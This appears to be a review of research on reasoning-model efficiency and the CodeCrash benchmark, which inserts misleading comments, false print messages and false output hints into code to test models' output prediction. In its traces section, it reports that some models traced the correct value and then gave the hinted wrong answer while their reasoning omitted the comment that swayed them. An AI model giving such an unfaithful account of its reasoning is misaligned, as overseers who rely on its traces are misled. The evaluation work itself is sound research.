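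| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Output tokens before | Output tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 1,700 | 2,900 |
| Distilled 8B model | 44.2% | 49.7% | 3,400 | 4,700 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.8% | 59.3% | 2,100 | 2,800 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.8% | 60.7% | 1,600 | 1,500 |

Three of the four models became more accurate while writing more, so a shorter trace is not always better. The instructions also changed what the models wrote, so the extra length alone may not explain the improvement.

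### The cost of stopping early

If a model often continues after it has found the answer, stopping it early should shorten its output with little loss of accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested this with a program that reads the reasoning as the model writes it and labels each part based on its wording. The program stops the model when it detects repeated redesign with little checking, when the model seems to have finished, or when the text repeats itself. The researchers then use a second request to get an answer from the reasoning so far.

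The table gives the results for output prediction. The token figures include the second request.

| Model | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped early | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 8B model | 44.2% | 40.6% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.8% | 51.6% | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.8% | 58.6% | 69% |

GLM-5.1 lost only 1.2 points while using less than a third of the tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 5.2 points, or about 9% of its right answers, so a good deal of the text that looked unproductive was still helping it answer correctly. Across all four tasks, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 7.4 points. The researchers did not compare their method with stopping at an arbitrary point that saves the same number of tokens, so we don't know how much detecting the patterns helped.

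In mathematics, Kang and colleagues stopped models after they stated a few plausible answers, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by up to 2.9%. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 could use nearly half as many tokens on school word problems without a substantial loss of accuracy. These savings may not carry over to program tracing, because a model often can't state a plausible output until it has followed the program to the end.

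#### Keeping the first half of a trace

In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a finished trace a model needs to write a solution. Their study covers code generation and bug fixing, not output prediction. They cut traces from four reasoning models at different points and gave the remaining text to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off. For comparison, Qwen3-32B also wrote a solution from each full trace.

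Keeping only the first half of each trace caused no statistically significant loss in accuracy, but the second half may still have helped. Accuracy fell in seven of the eight code-generation comparisons (four models on two benchmarks), by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The average change across all eight was a loss of about 1.4 points.

The model that wrote the solutions could also solve most of the problems by itself. The table shows this for Qwen3-32B's own traces.

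| Reasoning available to Qwen3-32B | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| First half of the trace | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Full trace | 76.8% | 70.1% |

On HumanEval Pro, the full trace added 5.7 points and the first half alone added 3.1, a little more than half the benefit. The comparison is approximate because the scores without reasoning come from separate runs. For bug fixing, every score was below 9%, which is too low to show whether the later reasoning matters.

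Huang and colleagues also tried using the trace's content to choose a better stopping point. Stopping when the text became repetitive removed only 2% to 6% of the reasoning in code generation, so verbatim repetition was rarely the main source of excess length. Stopping soon after the first complete piece of code removed 31% to 46%, but it helped some models and harmed others. Neither rule was consistently better than cutting every trace in half.

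Code-generation traces are well suited to being cut short, because a model may settle on an algorithm early and spend the rest of the trace checking it. Annotators classed 34.3% of the code-generation segments in a sample of these traces as verification. A trace of a program's execution has less that can be cut. If the example function received ten numbers and the trace stopped after five, the model would have to process the other five without writing down the totals.

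## Misleading comments and dead code: when the reasoning fails under distraction

Python ignores the meaning of variable names and comments, and *CodeCrash* tests whether models can do the same. It changes a program's text to hide or contradict what the code does, without changing the correct output. A model that relies on names and comments instead of following the code may then predict the wrong output.

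Lam and colleagues applied the changes to 1,279 problems, made up of the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 LiveCodeBench samples. They first removed existing comments and standardised the formatting, so that all versions of a program started from the same clean text. After each change, they ran the program on the test input to check that it still worked correctly.

### How the changes work

The table applies each change to the example function, which should still return True on [4, 3, 2].

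| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Renaming | `total` becomes `Var_2` |
| Rewritten conditions | `if n % 2 == 0` becomes `if (lambda: n % 2 == 0)()` |
| Dead code | `while False: TempVar1 = numbers` |
| False comments | `total += n  # This step is redundant and can be ignored during execution.` |
| False print messages | `print('This loop merely checks conditions without altering outcomes.')` |
| False hints | `return total > 3  # The return value is False` |

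Renaming replaces the names of functions, parameters and variables with placeholders. Rewritten conditions are longer expressions with the same meaning as the originals. Dead code includes loops and branches that never run, functions that would run forever but that nothing calls, and global variables that share a name with a local one. Lam and colleagues also combined these three structural changes in a single version, which might look like this:

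```python
Var_2 = 59
def f(Var_1):
    while False:
        Var_4 = Var_1
    Var_2 = 0
    for Var_3 in Var_1:
        if (lambda: Var_3 % 2 == 0)():
            Var_2 += Var_3
        else:
            Var_2 -= 1
    return Var_2 > 3
```

GPT-4o wrote the false comments and print messages as general statements about parts of a program, such as loops, conditions and return statements, and the researchers selected suitable ones by hand. In the full version of this change, false remarks appear throughout the program. The print messages change what the program displays but not what it returns.

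A false hint is a single comment that gives a specific wrong output. GPT-4o had to choose a value that was plausible for the program. For example, one function that returns 2 has a comment that gives the return value as 3. A reader can often see from one line that a general comment is false, but may have to trace the whole program to refute a hint.

### Models without reasoning training

The researchers first tested 17 ordinary language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models either answered directly or wrote out the program's execution step by step before answering. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

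| Change | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | CRUXEval, step by step | LiveCodeBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 2.4 | 8.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | not reported | not reported |
| All three structural changes | 13.2 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
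| False print messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.3 |
| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Lam and colleagues summarise these results using the relative drop, which is the loss as a share of the model's original score. In the final version of their paper, the average relative drop is 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% for step-by-step answers. In an earlier version, published under a different title, the second figure was 13.7%, and the detailed scores in these tables come from that version. In the averages, the combined structural changes count for half, false hints for a quarter, and false comments and print messages for an eighth each.

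The averages also hide large differences between models. With step-by-step answers, GPT-4o's relative drop was only 4.2%, while that of Qwen2.5-14B was 27.3%.

Renaming hurt models much more on LiveCodeBench, where programs have meaningful names, than on CRUXEval. This suggests that models use names to guess what a program does. But placeholder names also make a program harder to follow line by line, so guessing may not explain the whole loss.

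Writing out the steps helped most against false hints and least against false print messages. A model can leave a comment out of its trace, but a print statement runs as part of the program. A model that traces every line therefore tends to copy the false message into its reasoning and may later treat it as fact.

### What the traces show

The scores measure only the final output, but Lam and colleagues also published some of the models' step-by-step responses. These responses show that dead code and false text can cause different kinds of failure.

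Dead code led DeepSeek-V3 to write a wrong step when tracing a program. The program contained a loop that never runs, followed immediately by a line that does. DeepSeek-V3 correctly recognised that the loop would not run, but it treated the next line as part of the loop and skipped it. It therefore left the variable that the line updates empty, and answered 0 instead of 2. Checking the variable's value against an interpreter would detect this error.

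A false hint had a different effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program finds the longest stretch of a list that alternately goes up and down by 1. For [2, 3, 4, 3, 4] the answer is 4, but a comment gave it as 3. Claude traced the program correctly and recorded that `ans` had reached 4. It then wrote that the final value of `ans` was 3 and gave that as its answer. Without the hint, it wrote the same intermediate values and answered 4.

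In Claude's response, almost every value matches the interpreter, so its step accuracy would be high. But the last step is invalid, because the final value does not follow from the earlier steps. The trace is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, because it never mentions the comment that probably caused the change. Models sometimes misreport a correct result on unmodified programs too, but here the comparison without the comment makes the comment the likely cause.

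GPT-4o made a similar mistake with false comments. It worked out the correct dictionary, then answered as if the line that fills the dictionary had no effect. Its trace did not mention the comments either. Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, cited the false text. It also built the correct dictionary, but it answered with an empty list because a print message said the function always returns one.

False comments can even produce a flawed positive, a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. In input prediction, the model must find an input that produces a given output, and often several answers are correct. GPT-4o failed one such problem in its original form because it applied two operations in the wrong order. When false comments said that most operations had no effect, it chose an input that avoided those operations, which happened to be correct. Avoiding unnecessary operations is a sensible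 strategy, but the model chose it for a false reason. On average, false comments slightly improved direct answers in input prediction, by a relative 4.2%.

### Reasoning models on the same programs

Lam and colleagues then tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o3-mini, which they ran at low and high reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy on the unmodified LiveCodeBench programs and the change in percentage points.

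| Model | Unmodified programs | Structural changes combined | False comments | False print messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −0.6 | −12.3 | −3.6 | −19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

Dead code, renaming and rewritten conditions hardly affected the reasoning models, even in combination. Ordinary models lost 14.5 points from the same changes when they reasoned step by step. This is good evidence that the reasoning models didn't depend on meaningful names to find the right output.

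False hints hurt o3-mini much more than the other two models. DeepSeek-R1 lost three problems and QwQ-32B lost five, while o3-mini lost 94 at low effort and 136 at high effort. The pattern was similar but less extreme on CRUXEval, where o3-mini lost 10.9 points at low effort and 13.1 at high effort, compared with 2.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.8 for QwQ-32B.

Each reasoning model answered each question only once. This matters little for o3-mini, since random variation would be very unlikely to cause losses that large. But the difference between DeepSeek-R1's 0.6 and QwQ-32B's 1.0 is only two problems, so we shouldn't read much into it.

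The models that kept their accuracy also wrote much longer traces. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Unmodified programs | Structural changes combined | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | 543 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | 2,632 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | 1,618 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,518 | 2,488 | 3,713 |

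With a false hint, DeepSeek-R1 used almost three times as many tokens as without one, and QwQ-32B used about two and a half times as many. Some of this extra text may be useful, since tracing the program again is a reasonable response to a comment that contradicts the model's result, and both models nearly always ended with the right output. The extra text would be overthinking only if the model continued after a new trace had confirmed its result.

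In a separate test on CRUXEval, Lam and colleagues gradually increased the number of false comments. QwQ-32B's average reasoning trace grew from 1,391 tokens with no false comments to 1,814 with the most, while that of Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, fell from 295 to 275. Lam and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B tries to resolve every contradiction, whereas the ordinary model may reach an answer before fully analysing the code.

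These scores show that false hints rarely changed DeepSeek-R1's final answer, not that its longer traces were valid.

### Reasoning effort under false hints

More reasoning seems to make a model more vulnerable to false hints, based on the results for o3-mini. With hints added to LiveCodeBench problems, o3-mini answered 79.3% correctly at low reasoning effort but only 71.6% at high effort. Lam and colleagues suggest that internal reasoning can make a model more confused when it starts from a contradiction.

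*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes a similar effect outside programming. When models had to predict a number from several features, longer reasoning shifted them from reasonable assumptions towards plausible but irrelevant features. Showing them a few examples largely corrected this.

However, the evidence from o3-mini is weaker than it looks, because the researchers limited its responses to 20,000 tokens. At low effort, its longest reasoning on LiveCodeBench with false hints was 2,752 tokens, so the limit had no effect. At high effort, at least one response reached the limit, although the longest on unmodified programs was only 8,576 tokens. A response cut off at the limit would probably contain no answer and count as wrong.

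The paper doesn't say how many responses reached the limit, but we can calculate a maximum from the average. If a share x of the responses used 20,000 tokens, the average must be at least 20,000x. Since the average was 3,767,

x ≤ 3,767 / 20,000 ≈ 19%

At high effort, 28.4% of the responses were wrong, so at least 9 points of the loss came from responses that did not reach the limit. False hints therefore did lead o3-mini to wrong answers. But high and low effort differed by only 7.7 points, and cut-off responses could explain all of that difference. In that case, more effort would have made the model less likely to finish without making it more likely to accept a false hint.

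The difference is also much smaller on CRUXEval, where o3-mini scored 86.7% at low effort and 85.0% at high effort. With 800 questions and one answer to each, chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The LiveCodeBench result is less likely to be due to chance, but its 479 samples come from only 85 problems, so they provide less evidence than 479 independent samples would.

Higher effort also helped against the other kinds of false text, reducing the loss from false comments on LiveCodeBench from 12.3 to 5.6 points and the loss from false print messages from 3.6 to 0.6. One possible explanation is that a model can refute a general comment by checking the surrounding code, while a specific wrong output may lead it to search for an interpretation that makes the value correct.

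We can't check this explanation because o3-mini's reasoning is hidden. The model may have traced a program correctly and then changed its answer, as Claude did, or it may have accepted the hint without tracing the program. At low effort it used only 90 more tokens on average with hints than without them, which might mean that it often didn't trace the program, but we can't tell from an average what happened in the responses that were wrong.

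### How QwQ-32B collapsed

QwQ-32B's reasoning is visible, and it exceeded 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems with false hints. Lam and colleagues analyzed one of these cases in detail.

The function looks for three numbers, in the order they appear in a list, where the middle one is larger than the other two. It returns the smallest sum of any such group, or −1 if there is none. The list is [6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5], which falls and then rises, so no group qualifies and the correct output is −1. In the false hint, the return value is 12, the sum of the last three numbers.

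The researchers divided the trace into six stages:

1. The model traces both loops and correctly gets −1.
2. It checks the second loop and gets −1 again. It has not yet mentioned the hint.
3. It notices the hint, begins to question its result and traces the code repeatedly. It gets −1 every time.
4. It analyses the loop's condition in detail and still gets −1.
5. It searches for combinations of numbers that add up to 12 and invents explanations for why the output should be 12.
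6. It writes that it is confused, then repeats "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the evaluation stops it.

This reasoning collapse also shows a limit of rechecking. The model had confirmed the right output before it mentioned the hint, and each further check gave the same result, but the model still did not settle on that output. It first gave wrong explanations only when it stopped checking the program and started trying to justify the hint.

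In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues interpret this as a conflict in which the model tries both to justify the comment and to keep to its own reasoning, and can't do both. They add that the collapse is neither unique nor a "low-level glitch". The repeated checking began when the hint appeared in the trace, which supports their interpretation. QwQ-32B's longest trace on the unmodified LiveCodeBench programs was also much shorter, at 9,206 tokens, so the hints probably triggered the collapses.

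The final stage may simply result from a low sampling temperature. The paper's general settings include a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's choice of words less random, and low temperatures can make repetition more likely. A higher temperature might have allowed the model to escape the loop, although it might not have prevented the false explanations in the fifth stage.

Lam and colleagues also counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" in this trace. A quadratic curve fit the running total almost perfectly (R² = 0.9991), which they take as a sign that confusion builds on itself. But a running total can only rise, so a smooth curve will often fit it closely. The count also comes from one trace, so it doesn't show that other collapses develop the same way.

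Collapse was also rare, occurring in 0.8% of the problems with hints. It may still explain most of QwQ-32B's small loss of accuracy, because the model answered only five fewer problems correctly than before. In nearly all the other cases, it finished its reasoning and gave the right output. Some of o3-mini's longest responses could be similar collapses, but we can't check because its reasoning is hidden.

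### Whether trusting a comment is a mistake

Misleading comments don't change the correct output, because Python ignores comments. But a model can't run the code in these tests, and comments in real programs are usually written to help the reader. If a model has low confidence in its own trace, it may be reasonable to treat a comment as evidence.

We can make this more precise. Suppose a model's own trace gives the right output with probability a, a comment about the output is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the comment is more likely to be the right one when

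c(1 − a) > a(1 − c)

which simplifies to c > a. A model should therefore trust the comment only if comments are more reliable than its own tracing.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of such comments are right. A model that traces 65% of programs correctly, close to GPT-4o's score for direct answers on LiveCodeBench, should usually accept the comment when it conflicts with the model's own result, because the comment would be right in about 91% of these cases. A model that traces 99% correctly should usually reject the comment, because the model's result would be right about 84% of the time.

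By this standard, the losses of ordinary models answering directly are partly defensible. o3-mini's losses are much harder to defend, since at high effort it solved every unmodified LiveCodeBench problem. This argument holds only if a model knows how reliable its tracing is, and o3-mini may not. Outcome reward could also train a model to rely on comments, because copying a true comment earns the same reward as tracing the program. But DeepSeek-R1's training also rewarded final answers, and false hints hardly affected it, so outcome reward alone can't explain the difference.

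If models trust misleading comments only because they haven't been told what to do when comments and code conflict, an explicit instruction should solve the problem. Lam and colleagues tested this by telling three ordinary models to ignore comments and anything else that isn't code. The table shows the models' accuracy on LiveCodeBench when they answered step by step.

| Model | Unmodified programs | False comments | False comments, with instruction | False hints | False hints, with instruction |
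|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

The instruction helped DeepSeek-V3 considerably, so part of its loss probably came from an unclear prompt. The other two models improved little, and all three stayed below their original scores when the comments were false. When the models answered directly, the instruction made almost no difference; DeepSeek-V3's score with hints, for example, went from 47.7% to 47.8%. Confusion about how to treat comments therefore can't explain most of the losses, because the models kept using the false text after the prompt told them to ignore it.

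The researchers didn't report this test for the reasoning models, and the prompts may have put o3-mini at a disadvantage. With false hints on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 94.8% when it answered step by step, while o3-mini scored 71.6% at high effort. But GPT-4o's prompt included an example and an instruction to execute the program step by step. The researchers gave the reasoning models the prompt for direct answers, because these models already reason before they respond. That prompt has an instruction to give the exact output, but none to execute the code. An instruction to execute the program, or to ignore comments, might have prevented much of o3-mini's drop in accuracy.

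The false comments are also less realistic than the dead code. Real programs often contain outdated comments, but rarely false ones about so many of their loops, conditions and return values. The test is better at showing whether a model can be misled than at predicting how often ordinary code would mislead it.

### Later models

The reasoning models in CodeCrash all date from early 2025 or before, and later ones did better in some cases. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a broader evaluation of coding models, applied the CodeCrash changes to new programs from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, and also hid the function names. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for the seven reasoning models.

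| Model | Accuracy on unmodified programs | Structural changes combined | False comments | False print messages | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | −1.5% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −5.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6% | −4.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
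| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |

GPT-5 was almost unaffected. The published scores are consistent with a test of about 208 programs, so its losses and gains of 0.5% are one program each. False hints hurt OpenAI's later models less than they hurt o3-mini. They reduced o4-mini's accuracy by 6.8%, and false comments reduced it more, whereas o3-mini lost more from false hints than from false comments.

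Models differ so much in which changes hurt them that no single change can measure vulnerability to distraction in general. Qwen3-235B lost more than a quarter of its right answers to false comments, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 did well with false comments but had the largest loss from structural changes. DeepSeek-R1 lost 5.9% with false hints, compared with 0.6% on LiveCodeBench, so its resistance to hints also seems to depend on which programs are tested.

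Gao and colleagues write that all the models they tested had substantial losses, but GPT-5's average change was zero. Their text also gives the average loss from false comments as 20.0%, but the individual scores for all 16 models, including nine that answered directly, average 16.0%. The study shares researchers with CodeCrash and uses its methods, so it is more an update than an independent confirmation.

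These scores show that at least two reasoning models from 2025 could ignore nearly all the false text in this test. They are already a generation or more out of date, so they don't show how current models respond to it. They also measure only final outputs, not whether GPT-5's steps were right.
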